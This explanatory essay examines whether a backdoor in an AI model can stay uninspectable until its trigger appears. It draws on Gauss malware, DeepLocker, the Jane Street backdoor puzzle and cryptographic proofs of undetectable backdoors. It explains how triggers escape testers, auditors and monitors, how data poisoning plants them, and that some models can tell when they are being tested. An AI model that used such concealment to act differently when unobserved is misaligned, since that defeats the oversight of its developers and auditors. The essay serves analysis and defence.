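# Can a model's hidden conditional behaviour be made uninspectable until its trigger environment appears?

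## What it means for a hidden behaviour to be uninspectable

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that appears only when a particular condition holds. Otherwise the model works as its users expect, so ordinary use gives them no reason to suspect it. Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the American standards institute. Researchers have since planted backdoors in the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

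Gauss, a piece of espionage malware, is a stricter form of the same idea. Its makers encrypted part of it with a key that the program computes from facts about the target's computer, a technique called environmental keying. The key is not stored in the file, so analysts with a complete copy could not work out what the encrypted part did. Whether a behaviour in an AI model can be made equally unreadable until its trigger appears depends partly on cryptography and partly on how training works. The answer determines how much anyone can learn by examining a model before its release.

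### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between units, and during training an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to suit the model to a task or make it safer.

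A finished model is mostly a file of weights, with some code to run them. Microsoft describes the weights as "large tables of numbers" in a February 2026 security blog post. A language model takes in a prompt, the text someone sends it, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

An inspector can have a trained model's whole file and still be unable to find a hidden behaviour simply by reading it, because nobody wrote the model's rules down. In ordinary software, a hidden condition requires an instruction that tests for it, and a patient reader can find that instruction. Security tools can flag a change to code, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, whereas a behaviour that a model learned from doctored training examples is mixed in with everything else it learned.

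### Trigger and payload

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle in which contestants hunted for backdoors that the firm had trained into language models. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a contestant's write-up, describes the easiest, a harmless warm-up in which the model answered with the golden ratio when a prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi. The digits are the trigger, the input or circumstance that switches the backdoor on. Answering with the golden ratio is the payload, which is what the model does once triggered.

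The trigger condition, the rule that determines which inputs the model treats as triggers, is separate from the trigger the designer picks. Training produces a condition that fits the examples, and it may be wider than the designer wanted. Jane Street meant the 15 digits to be the trigger, but the model often responded to any mention of pi.

A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the input, not just an odd string of characters. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists inserted words, random strings, a writing style and a pattern of sentence structure. A trigger can also be a date or signs that the model is in real use. Payloads vary as much, from changing language to quietly inserting security flaws into code.

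### What can be hidden, and from whom

"Hidden" can refer to the fact that a backdoor exists, to what triggers it, or to what it does. Jane Street's contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, because the organisers had announced it, but they didn't know the triggers or payloads. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first main model, while nobody fully identified the other two. Similarly, analysts could see that Gauss contained an encrypted section. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) began a line of cryptographic work that tries to hide the backdoor's existence, so that an inspector has no more reason to suspect the backdoored model than any other.

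Some of these secrets reveal more than others. Anyone who learns the trigger can type it in and watch the payload, which also proves that the backdoor exists. An inspector who cannot detect a backdoor at all therefore cannot recover its trigger. But an inspector can know that a backdoor exists and still fail to find its trigger, as most of the puzzle's contestants did. Knowing the payload helps somewhat. An investigator who suspects that a model writes insecure code on cue can search for prompts that produce it, whereas one with no suspicion must first decide what would count as misbehaviour.

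How well a conditional behaviour stays hidden depends on what the inspector can access. With black-box access, the inspector can only send prompts and read the replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

An auditor with white-box access has the model's full weights and architecture. The auditor can watch the activations (the numbers that pass between units as the model runs), compute how a small change to the input would alter the output, compare the weights with those of an earlier version, or train the model further and observe the effect. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that such access allows substantially more scrutiny than queries alone, and that records of the training data and methods help as well. The Jane Street puzzle is a small example. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor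 Models*, another contestant's account, records that entrants received the complete weights as well as a way to send prompts. In *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, a contestant reports cracking some of the models by white-box methods after prompting had failed.

A monitor works while the model is in use and has to judge whether each input is triggering a backdoor as it arrives. It may or may not have access to the weights. For instance, a company that deploys another firm's model usually has the prompts, the logs and the record of the model's actions, but not the weights. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes this as grey-box access.

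The monitor has a large advantage over the other two inspectors because it never has to guess the trigger. Someone who wants the payload must supply the trigger or wait for it to occur, and either way the monitor can observe it. But the backdoor can do harm as soon as the trigger appears, so a monitor that recognises the trigger too late can only explain harm already done.

### Guessing the trigger

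In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer questions such as the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A backdoored version does the same unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user's suggestion. That phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a tester trying every sequence of that length would have about 5.8 × 10^18 to check.

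Round the vocabulary up to 50,000. The number of possible four-token phrases is then

50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 × 50,000 = 6.25 × 10^18.

A tester who sends 1,000 prompts a second would need about 200 million years (6.25 × 10^15 seconds) to try every four-token phrase from a 50,000-token vocabulary. Testing a thousand times faster would still take 200,000 years, and each additional token in the trigger multiplies the work by 50,000. The largest model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, so trying every four-token phrase at 1,000 prompts a second would take about 17 billion years.

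If the trigger is instead the calendar year, it has only a few dozen plausible values. The same tester can try them all in a fraction of a second, provided that the tester thinks to vary the year and the test prompts convey it in a form the model responds to. A trigger's resistance to this kind of search, like a password's, depends on how many values it could have had.

The 200-million-year estimate assumes that the tester searches blindly and must find one exact phrase, and either assumption can fail in practice. Testing all 10^15 strings of fifteen digits at the same rate would take about 30,000 years, but people solved Jane Street's warm-up within the contest because pi is a natural thing to try and the model reacted to the mere mention of it. Microsoft found that language model backdoors often respond to partial or corrupted versions of their triggers, and that in some models a single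 token of the original is enough. If any one of four tokens were enough to set off the backdoor, the tester would need at most 50,000 prompts, which would take 50 seconds.

An auditor who has the weights can search for a trigger without guessing phrases. Khilar subtracts the trusted original model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves exactly what fine-tuning changed. Khilar then measures how strongly those changes act on each token in the vocabulary. This ranking alone is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model produce much the same ranking, so Khilar scores each token against what is normal for a handful of clean fine-tunes. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, this method ranked "ledger" first of 49,152 tokens without running the model. However, the models are small, the task is artificial, and Khilar shows that an attacker who knows the method can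 defeat it. Even so, the number of phrases a tester might have to try is a poor guide to how hard the auditor's task is.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers usually send a large sample of realistic prompts and look for anything wrong, rather than trying to enumerate triggers. Suppose they send 10,000 prompts and the payload never appears. If the backdoor fires on a fraction p of such prompts, the chance of no hits in 10,000 independent tries is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the firing rate is below about 0.03%.

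If an event never occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that did not appear in a clinical trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, warns that the drug may still cause such side effects.

A hidden behaviour that fires at just under the 0.03% limit would still fire almost 300,000 times a day in a model that handles a billion queries daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies how much evidence it takes to certify AI agents, traces this difficulty to work on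 software reliability in the early 1990s.

More tests would solve that problem, though they take more work, but the limit would still hold only for inputs like those tested. If the trigger never occurs in the kinds of prompt the testers use, the firing rate in the test will be zero whether they run ten thousand prompts or ten billion. That result is correct for those prompts but doesn't show what the model does when the trigger appears.

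Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest supplier. The bank tests the model on a sample of typical applications and correctly finds it accurate. The supplier then sells customers a service that alters a few insignificant digits of an application so that the model always approves it. The bank's sample contained no applications altered this way, because none existed until the supplier began selling the service.

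Better statistics have not removed this restriction. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for deciding when to stop testing. It maintains an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure nobody has yet seen, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it before stopping. The guarantee applies to tasks drawn from the distribution the developer expects in use, and the method extends to test tasks drawn from a different distribution if the difference is known. Someone who plants a backdoor decides when the trigger will start to appear and has no reason to tell the developer, so the developer may not know how use will differ from the tests.

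Jones and colleagues instead forecast rare failures from prompts that almost cause them. They measure the small probabilities of bad output on these prompts and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. They also assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. Even if they do, a backdoor with a sharp trigger would probably make the extrapolation fail, because prompts without the trigger may not raise the probability of bad output at all.

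### Four questions to ask of any hidden backdoor

A claim that nobody can find a backdoor means little until it answers these questions:

- What is hidden: the existence of the backdoor, its trigger, or its payload?
- From whom: a tester with prompts, an auditor with the weights, or a monitor who sees the inputs in use?
- How did the behaviour get into the model?
- What would reveal it?

An attacker's access to a model limits what they can build. NIST distinguishes attackers who control some of the training data, those who control the model's parameters directly, and those who control the source code of the training algorithm. Data poisoning, or installing a backdoor by adding chosen examples to the training data, requires the least access. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents sufficed for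 models of very different sizes, though one of the backdoors they studied only switched the model's output from English to German. But a poisoner relies on ordinary training to turn the examples into a working trigger condition, and training may produce an imprecise one or none. A supplier who sets the weights does not have this constraint, nor does one who tampers with the random numbers that training starts from, as in one of the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues. A proof about what such a supplier can hide therefore does not carry over to someone who can only post documents on the web.

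A lucky prompt, a comparison with an earlier copy of the weights, or a record of who changed the training data may reveal the backdoor, and all of these are available before release. In the case most like Gauss, only the trigger would reveal the payload, and the inspector has to wait for someone else to supply it.

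## Gauss: malware that only its target could decrypt

In 1998, fourteen years before anyone found Gauss, Riordan and Schneier described the principle behind it in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*. The paper is about mobile agents, programs that travel across a network and run on other people's computers. The owner of any such computer can read everything in the program. Smart cards can be built with tamper-resistant hardware, but software has no equivalent, so a key carried inside the program protects nothing.

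Riordan and Schneier therefore left the key out. Their agent carries an encrypted message and a method of searching its surroundings for the data from which to compute the key. Until it comes across that data it can't decrypt its own instructions, which is why they call it clueless. A footnote compares such agents to the sleepers of *The Manchurian Candidate*, a Cold War film in which a brainwashed soldier doesn't know his mission until someone gives him the cue. (AI researchers later used the name "sleeper agents" for language models with trained backdoors.)

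The agent has to recognise the right data without containing a description of it, so it uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Many computer systems check passwords in the same way. They store only the function's output for the correct password and compare it with the output for whatever the user types. Someone who reads the agent can't work out which environment triggers it, just as someone who steals the stored value can't work out the password.

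In one of Riordan and Schneier's harmless examples, Alice wants to know whether anyone has patented a smoke detector with a snooze button, but she doesn't want to tell the owner of the patent database what she is looking for, so she sends a clueless agent. The owner can read the whole program, but he will learn her idea only if he already has a description of it to try. Riordan and Schneier also foresaw a virus with special instructions that nobody could read without knowing which organisation's network the virus was meant for.

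### Guessing the environment, or faking it

An analyst who has captured such a program can test a list of likely environments one by one, as a password cracker works through a dictionary. The analyst also controls everything the program can observe, and so can give it false information about where it is running. Riordan and Schneier call this "Cartesian deception", presumably after the demon in Descartes who deceives a thinker about the entire outside world. The program has no defence against false information as such, so it is safe only while the analyst doesn't know which environment to fake.

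Riordan and Schneier did not compute keys from the date alone, because anyone could guess such a key by trying every date. Their time-based designs depend on an outside server that withholds a secret until the chosen time. They acknowledge that the server is a weak point, because its operator could cooperate with the analyst.

They also concede that anyone who has both the program and the environment that activates it will learn everything, but add that this is often not a problem. It may not be one for an attacker, since the environment belongs to the victim, who doesn't know that it is a key. But it gives investigators their most promising way to find out what the program does.

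### What Kaspersky's analysts could and could not read

Kaspersky Lab (2012), the Russian antivirus company, discovered Gauss by looking for malware that resembled Flame, an earlier espionage program. Gauss stole browser passwords, online banking credentials and details of the computers it infected. The company had recorded more than 2,500 infections since late May 2012, most of them in the Middle East, and it attributed Gauss to a nation-state. Its researchers analysed most of Gauss in the usual way, except for a module that travelled on infected USB sticks.

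*The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, a post on Kaspersky's research blog Securelist, reports that the company's researchers could read the code that gathers names from the computer, derives a key from them and tests whether the key is right. From that test they could tell that one of the names belonged to an installed program and began with an unusual character, perhaps an Arabic or Hebrew letter or a symbol such as a tilde. The encrypted part was large enough to hold industrial sabotage code like that of Stuxnet, the worm that attacked uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. But the researchers couldn't read that part, so they did not know what it would do or to whom.

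Stuxnet had also been selective, spreading to more than 100,000 computers but doing its damage only at Natanz. *Puzzle box* (Goodin, 2013) explains that Stuxnet's makers wrote its conditions as plain if/then checks and left the code behind them unprotected. Within weeks, researchers had read the checks and the sabotage code and understood what both were for. Unlike Stuxnet's payload, Gauss's was unreadable without the trigger.

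The analysts tried millions of combinations of known names without success. In August 2012 they published samples of the encrypted data and asked anyone interested in cryptology or mathematics to help. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, thought they were asking for the wrong kind of help. He predicted on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that nobody would break the payload through a weakness in the ciphers, even though they were old-fashioned. He expected a break to come from searching through possible names on fast graphics processors, or from luck.

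At the end of 2012 Jens Steube, who wrote the password-recovery tool hashcat, released a free program that used graphics cards to crack Gauss's encryption. According to Securelist's *Hashcat’s GPU-accelerated Gauss encryption cracker* (2012), the program tried 489,000 guesses a second on a single card, more than 30 times the speed of an ordinary processor. At that rate ten million guesses take about 20 seconds, and a list of names that gave a trillion combinations would take 24 days.

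Nobody had a list that they knew to contain the right names. Karsten Nohl, a cryptographer whom Goodin interviewed, expected the names of Windows programs to be a fairly small set by the standards of password cracking, but said no complete list exists. Trying every possible string of characters instead would "literally take forever". The target's own staff might also have written and named the program, in which case it might not be on any list. The investigators had the malware but not the environment it was looking for, and Boldizsár Bencsáth, of a cryptography laboratory in Budapest, said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012) that he did not expect a break without more information from victims.

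Goodin reported in March 2013 that the payload was still undeciphered. Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* that they knew of nobody who had decrypted it since. It may have been decrypted without any published report. An intelligence agency that succeeded would have had good reason to keep quiet, and if Gauss ever reached its target, the payload decrypted itself there with no analyst watching.

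Analysts could see that Gauss carried an encrypted payload. Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode told Dark Reading that the payload's presence was itself revealing, and he guessed that it was the weapon. The trigger was perhaps the best-hidden part. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky said that even a successful decryption would not directly reveal which system the attackers were targeting. He presumably meant decryption with a key recovered by some means other than guessing the names, because a correct guess would reveal at least those names.

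### Why most encrypted malware is easier to read

Malware often uses encryption, but usually less effectively than Gauss did. Asghar and colleagues found that most encrypted malware carries both its key and its decryption code. A skilled analyst can find the key, or simply run the program and let it decrypt itself. Of the techniques they reviewed, all those that are hard to undo depend on some form of environmental keying.

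They also prove why this should be so, assuming that a manageable number of test inputs is enough to tell the programs in question apart. A detector can record how known malware responds to those inputs and look for the same responses in new programs, without reading any code. It will catch any disguised program that behaves exactly like the original on every input. To escape this detector, malware has to behave differently in the laboratory than on the target's machine.

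In Asghar and colleagues' model, false alarms count against a detector as well as misses, so it cannot flag every program that contains encryption. Legitimate companies also encrypt and scramble code, often to protect intellectual property. An encrypted section is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the program is malicious.

A well-funded team built Gauss with one target in mind. Four years before its discovery, Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues had asked in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* (2008) whether software could automatically add the same kind of protection to existing malware. They wanted to warn the builders of automated analysers, some of which find hidden behaviour by exploring both sides of every condition in a program. They tested a prototype on seven malicious Linux programs in which they had identified 92 triggers by hand.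 It concealed the code behind 87 of those triggers from analysers that know nothing about a program's likely inputs.

They graded each result by the kind of value that the trigger condition tested:

| Value that the condition tested | Triggers | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Text, such as a password or a typed command | 59 | Strong |
| A whole number | 28 | Medium |
| A yes/no flag | 2 | Weak |
| Conditions the tool could not convert | 3 | None |

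The first two rows make up the 87 successes; Sharif and colleagues counted the rest as failures. All 28 medium cases came from one worm, which takes its commands as numbers. Most of the strong cases came from a program that controls networks of hijacked computers and takes its commands as text.

The grades reflect how many values an analyst would have to try. A yes/no flag needs at most two attempts. A 32-bit whole number has about 4.3 billion possible values, but one graphics card could try them all in under two and a half hours at the speed of Steube's Gauss program. Knowing where a value comes from shortens the search further. Sharif and colleagues note that if the program reads the value from the system clock, the analyst only needs to try valid dates. Strong encryption does not help in these cases, because the analyst is guessing the input, and the program will turn a correct guess into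 the key.

The prototype also could not handle a condition that accepts a range, such as any day from the 11th to the 19th of the month, because a key has to come from one exact value.

The figure of 87 out of 92 therefore applies only to one class of automated tool in 2008. Sharif and colleagues propose that defenders record a malicious program's surroundings as well as collecting the program itself. If a hijacked computer has received the secret command over the network, a recording of that traffic contains the key.

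### DeepLocker: a neural network as the lock

Much of what identifies a target is inexact. Two photographs of the same person never match pixel for pixel, so a one-way function would give a different result for each. In August 2018, IBM researchers showed one way around this at Black Hat, a security conference. The abstract of their talk, IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018), describes the method as a proof of concept, built to find out what attackers might do with existing AI tools.

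The researchers hid the WannaCry ransomware inside a working video-conferencing application. The application passed camera images to a neural network they had trained to recognise one person's face. For everyone else, the application worked normally. When the target sat down in front of the camera, the network produced the key and the ransomware ran. According to the abstract, antivirus engines and malware sandboxes (isolated computers where analysts run and observe suspicious programs) did not detect it.

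In a blog post about the work, IBM Research (2018) says that an analyst with the network would struggle to work out what kind of target it detects, which specific target that is, and what the payload does. The target might be a face, a voice, a place or a feature of the computer. IBM Research calls it "virtually impossible" to try every input that might be the trigger.

IBM argues for that claim without measuring how long an analyst would need, and the argument is weaker for some targets than for others. An analyst who sees an application send camera pictures to a neural network can guess that it is looking for something visible. If the likely victims are a few thousand politicians and executives, the analyst can use Cartesian deception by showing the network their public photographs. By contrast, the folder name that would have unlocked Gauss may never have left its owner's computer.

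Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company High-Tech Bridge, told SecurityWeek that existing defences could deal with such attacks and that he saw no reason to panic. IBM had not seen anything like DeepLocker in real attacks at the time, but said it would not be surprised if someone were already using something similar. Among other defences, the post recommends comparing an application's behaviour across many users' devices and raising an alarm when it does something unexpected, but this works only once the payload has started to run somewhere.

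DeepLocker was an early case of a neural network being used to protect a hidden payload. The network only recognised the target and supplied the key. The payload was conventional ransomware, encrypted and separate from the network, and it would have worked equally well with a different locking mechanism. In a language model with a backdoor, by contrast, the same weights usually both recognise the trigger and produce the harmful output.

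### Looking for the target, or looking for the test

*Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, distinguishes two ways malware can stay inactive while being examined. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and runs if it finds none. Malware with environmental keying checks for a particular value expected on the target's computer and cannot decrypt its payload without it.

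A laboratory can defeat sandbox checks by making its sandbox more realistic, and some now run suspicious programs on real hardware for that reason. This does little against a keyed program like Gauss, which won't decrypt on the wrong computer, however realistic that computer is. AI models that can tell when someone is testing them resemble the malware that checks for a sandbox, so more realistic tests may help with those models.

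The boundary is less clear in practice. MITRE's entry, last updated in October 2025, names ten groups and pieces of malware as examples. One of them, Pikabot, stops if the computer's language is one of several, including Russian and Ukrainian. That looks more like avoiding the wrong victims than decrypting for the right one. But several others derive keys from details of the victim's machine, and states are no longer the only ones using the technique. The security company Elastic describes TCLBANKER, a banking trojan that targets 59 Brazilian banking, fintech and cryptocurrency sites and decrypts its payload only in the right environment.

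MITRE's advice to defenders appears under the heading "Do Not Mitigate". Its first reason is that the keying protects bystanders, since the payload will not run on a computer that the attacker did not intend to hit. The second is that an attacker can build a key from almost anything, so there is no standard set of values to guard. MITRE recommends measures that don't require anyone to read the payload in advance. Defenders can stop the attacker's tools from running at an earlier stage and watch for malicious behaviour afterwards. While the malware is at work, they can also look for a program that rapidly collects facts about the computer, decrypts something and then runs it.

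### What a model would need to match Gauss

A nearly correct guess at the trigger would have to give an analyst no hint about what to try next. Gauss's check fails in the same way whether a name is wrong by one character or entirely wrong. Trained backdoors tend to be much more tolerant of inexact triggers, as Jane Street's contestants found with pi.

The payload would also have to depend on the trigger's content, not just its presence. Stuxnet's trigger only controlled whether its payload ran, so analysts could read the payload without the trigger. An auditor with white-box access to a model can likewise change its activations directly and try to set off a behaviour without knowing its usual trigger. If the weights already hold everything the model needs to misbehave, the behaviour can in principle be found, however hard that is with present methods, and better interpretability tools would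 make it easier. Such tools would not have helped Kaspersky, whose analysts understood how Gauss worked but lacked the input needed to decrypt its payload.

That input has to be one that testers will not guess or reproduce in a test. The calendar year would not work, but a phrase that only the attacker knows might, as might a name used inside a single organisation, if it reliably appears in what the model reads. People misspell names and rephrase sentences, so a dependable trigger condition has to tolerate variation, but each variation it accepts gives a searcher one more input to hit by chance. DeepLocker's builders faced the same conflict.

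Even a model that met all of these requirements would be easier than Gauss to investigate after it activated. Riordan and Schneier point out that an agent can discard its earlier form once it has activated, so nobody who examines it later can tell what condition triggered it. A model's weights normally stay the same during use, so anyone who has kept the model and the prompt that triggered the backdoor can reproduce the behaviour.

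Gauss also had ordinary program code to derive its key and decrypt its payload. A supplier could ship a model with similar code and an encrypted file, but an auditor would see the file, as Kaspersky saw Gauss's encrypted section, and have reason to question it. To hide the payload in the weights, the supplier would need the network's own arithmetic to do what that code does, while the network still looked like any other.

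## The 2022 proof that a backdoor can be undetectable

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some simple networks can contain a backdoor and still look like any other. In their loan example, a supplier called Snoogle trains a model to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Besides checking the model's accuracy, the bank would like to know whether someone can turn a refusal into an approval by changing an application very slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether any test could reveal this.

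Snoogle keeps a secret backdoor key. Anyone who has the key can take any application and compute a nearly identical one that gets the opposite answer. Each application has its own altered version, which can't be worked out without the key. Unlike in Jane Street's warm-up, there is no single password to discover.

### Undetectability as a game

Cryptographers usually make a phrase like "nobody can tell" precise with a game. A referee tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee trains a model honestly, and if tails, the referee gets one from the dishonest supplier. An inspector then examines the model and guesses where it came from. A blind guess is right half the time, and the backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can do noticeably better.

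The inspector has black-box access to the model in one version of the game and white-box access in the other. An inspector is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as the square or cube. An inspector that tries all 2^n combinations of n bits is not efficient in this sense.

A backdoor that passes this test is computationally undetectable, which means that, under a stated mathematical assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Statistical undetectability is a higher standard, which requires backdoored and clean models to be so alike in distribution that even unlimited computing power could not separate them. The 2022 proofs establish only computational undetectability, so they do not rule out an algorithm that could expose the backdoor.

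In both versions of the game, if honest training gives an accurate model, the backdoored model must be accurate too, because otherwise the inspector could win by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, triggers must be vanishingly rare among ordinary inputs. A model with a backdoor that meets the definition will therefore perform normally in ordinary tests.

The inspector only has to decide whether the model came from honest training, a narrower question than whether it contains anything strange. If honest training produces models that nobody can interpret, the supplier has more room to hide something, but the supplier must also imitate honest training very closely. Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs cover someone who builds the model. They doubt that data poisoning could imitate honest training closely enough, because existing defences can detect the statistical traces that poisoned examples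 leave.

### Finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

The black-box result applies to any classifier, and the supplier doesn't need the training data. It relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update came from them. The signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages they chose.

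In this version of the backdoor, an input is a trigger only if it contains a valid signature. On every other input, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the original. Any input on which the two models differ must therefore contain a valid signature, so a tester who could efficiently find one without the signing key could efficiently forge signatures. If forging is infeasible, finding such an input is infeasible too. A tester who never finds one gets identical answers from both models and can't use those answers to tell which model has the backdoor.

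Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction. It shows that the tester could succeed only by breaking something that people have better reasons to trust, which is weaker than proving outright that the tester must fail. The assumption here is that one-way functions exist, which is about as modest as any assumption in cryptography. It is enough to guarantee that signature schemes exist, and Riordan and Schneier's clueless agents already relied on it.

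Even a tester who has all the weights cannot feasibly produce a trigger without the secret key. Such a tester may well find the backdoor, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model. An auditor who noticed the check would be in something like the position of Kaspersky's analysts, who could see an encrypted payload but could not decrypt it. The auditor would be much better off, however, because this backdoor only changes the model's answer, and the auditor could read, force or remove that change. The model also has to contain the public key to check signatures, so an auditor who located the key could easily check every incoming application and block any triggers.

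Signatures also make the backdoor what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable. A bank clerk who collects a thousand doctored applications, each alongside its original, still can't use them to work out how to doctor another. Snoogle could therefore sell its service to one customer after another without any of them learning how to do it. Someone without the key might still find a slightly altered input that the classifier gets wrong, since most classifiers have such inputs, known as adversarial examples. The theorem shows only that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones.

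The bank might try to disrupt the backdoor by training the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, because for any network there is another of similar size that gives the same answers and does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. The bank would presumably notice that the training had no effect, which would be a clue that someone had tampered with the network.

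### Weights that give nothing away

The white-box results cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It uses a network with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. The honest procedure fills that layer with random numbers and trains only the final layer, which combines the hidden layer's outputs. The other result concerns one-hidden-layer networks of random ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

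In both cases the supplier cheats only in choosing the random numbers. In the Fourier case, the supplier can run exactly the program the bank specified on the bank's data, and could prove it. An inspector who gets the weights, the training data and the random numbers still can't detect the backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

This proof is also a reduction. A test that could distinguish the supplier's random numbers from honest ones would solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For random Fourier features, the problem is continuous learning with errors. The solver receives many random points in a high-dimensional space, each with a number attached, and must decide whether the numbers are pure noise or follow a repeating pattern along one secret direction, with small errors added. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that this is as hard as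 finding approximately short vectors in arbitrary lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and finding a short vector means finding a grid point close to the origin. Nobody knows an efficient way to do this in hundreds of dimensions, although it is easy to do by eye in two.

For the ReLU networks, the proof depends on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA, is hard. The task is to distinguish pure noise from noise that varies slightly more along one direction, which involves only a few of the many quantities measured. The evidence that this is hard comes from a graph problem called planted clique.

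The changes that trigger the Fourier backdoor can also be very small. For an input of d numbers, the change must be about d^ε in size, where ε can be any positive number, whereas naturally occurring adversarial examples need a change of about √d. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, d^ε is about 2.5 and √d is 100. These formulas describe how the sizes grow with d and ignore constant factors, so they mean little for a loan application with five entries and are more relevant to an image with thousands of pixels.

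The proof implies that if a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, but also admits an undetectable backdoor, then there are other classifiers in which every input has an adversarial example. No efficient test can tell the two kinds of classifier apart. The bank therefore could not confirm that its model was robust by examining it, however good the training method was supposed to be.

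The white-box backdoors are easier to copy than the signature-based one. Anyone who has seen one backdoored input can alter any other input in the same way. Snoogle's first customer could start selling altered applications too, and a bank that caught one could learn how to make its own and prove that the backdoor existed. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They considered obfuscation, the cryptographic scrambling of programs, but concluded that its known guarantees were too weak to settle the question.

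"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also describes its white-box results as a proof of concept, because in practice training usually adjusts all the weights, including the ones initialized at random. Whether a white-box backdoor could survive such training was another open question, and attempts to extend the proof to deep networks came later.

### How well the proof fits a hidden conditional behaviour

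Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box backdoors hide their existence, whereas Gauss hid the contents of its payload but not the fact that it had one. The backdoors have hardly any payload to hide, because a backdoor in a classifier with two possible answers can only switch one answer to the other. If the bank learned that its model had a backdoor, it would know at once what the backdoor did. The theorems therefore don't show that a network can contain a long and complicated behaviour that nobody can read.

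The triggers also differ. Gauss looked for names already on the target's computer, so its makers didn't have to be involved when it found them. In the loan example, someone with the key must alter each application before the customer submits it. That suits fraud, where a customer always wants the loan, but it doesn't describe a model that changes its behaviour when a certain year begins or when it leaves the laboratory.

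The definition does not easily cover such cases because it assumes a fixed distribution of ordinary inputs in which triggers are vanishingly rare. A circumstance that came up regularly in those inputs could not be the trigger, because black-box testers would encounter it. A future date is absent from today's inputs but will be in all of them later, and a single fixed distribution cannot represent that change.

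The need for a key holder restricts attacks on language models less than attacks on loan models, because many language models read web pages and emails written by strangers. An attacker with the key could prepare a text and wait for the model to read it. But the white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer that answer yes or no, and they don't automatically extend to models that write long replies. For such models, the 2022 paper mainly contributes its definitions and a warning that failing to find a backdoor is weak evidence that there isn't one.

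### What the assumptions are worth in December 2026

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and the autumn of 2026 was a bad season for unproved assumptions about hardness. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the 1999 conjecture that 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes/no variables, takes exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

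2^O(n log log n / √log n).

That is only slightly less than exponential. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold under a weaker one from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents.

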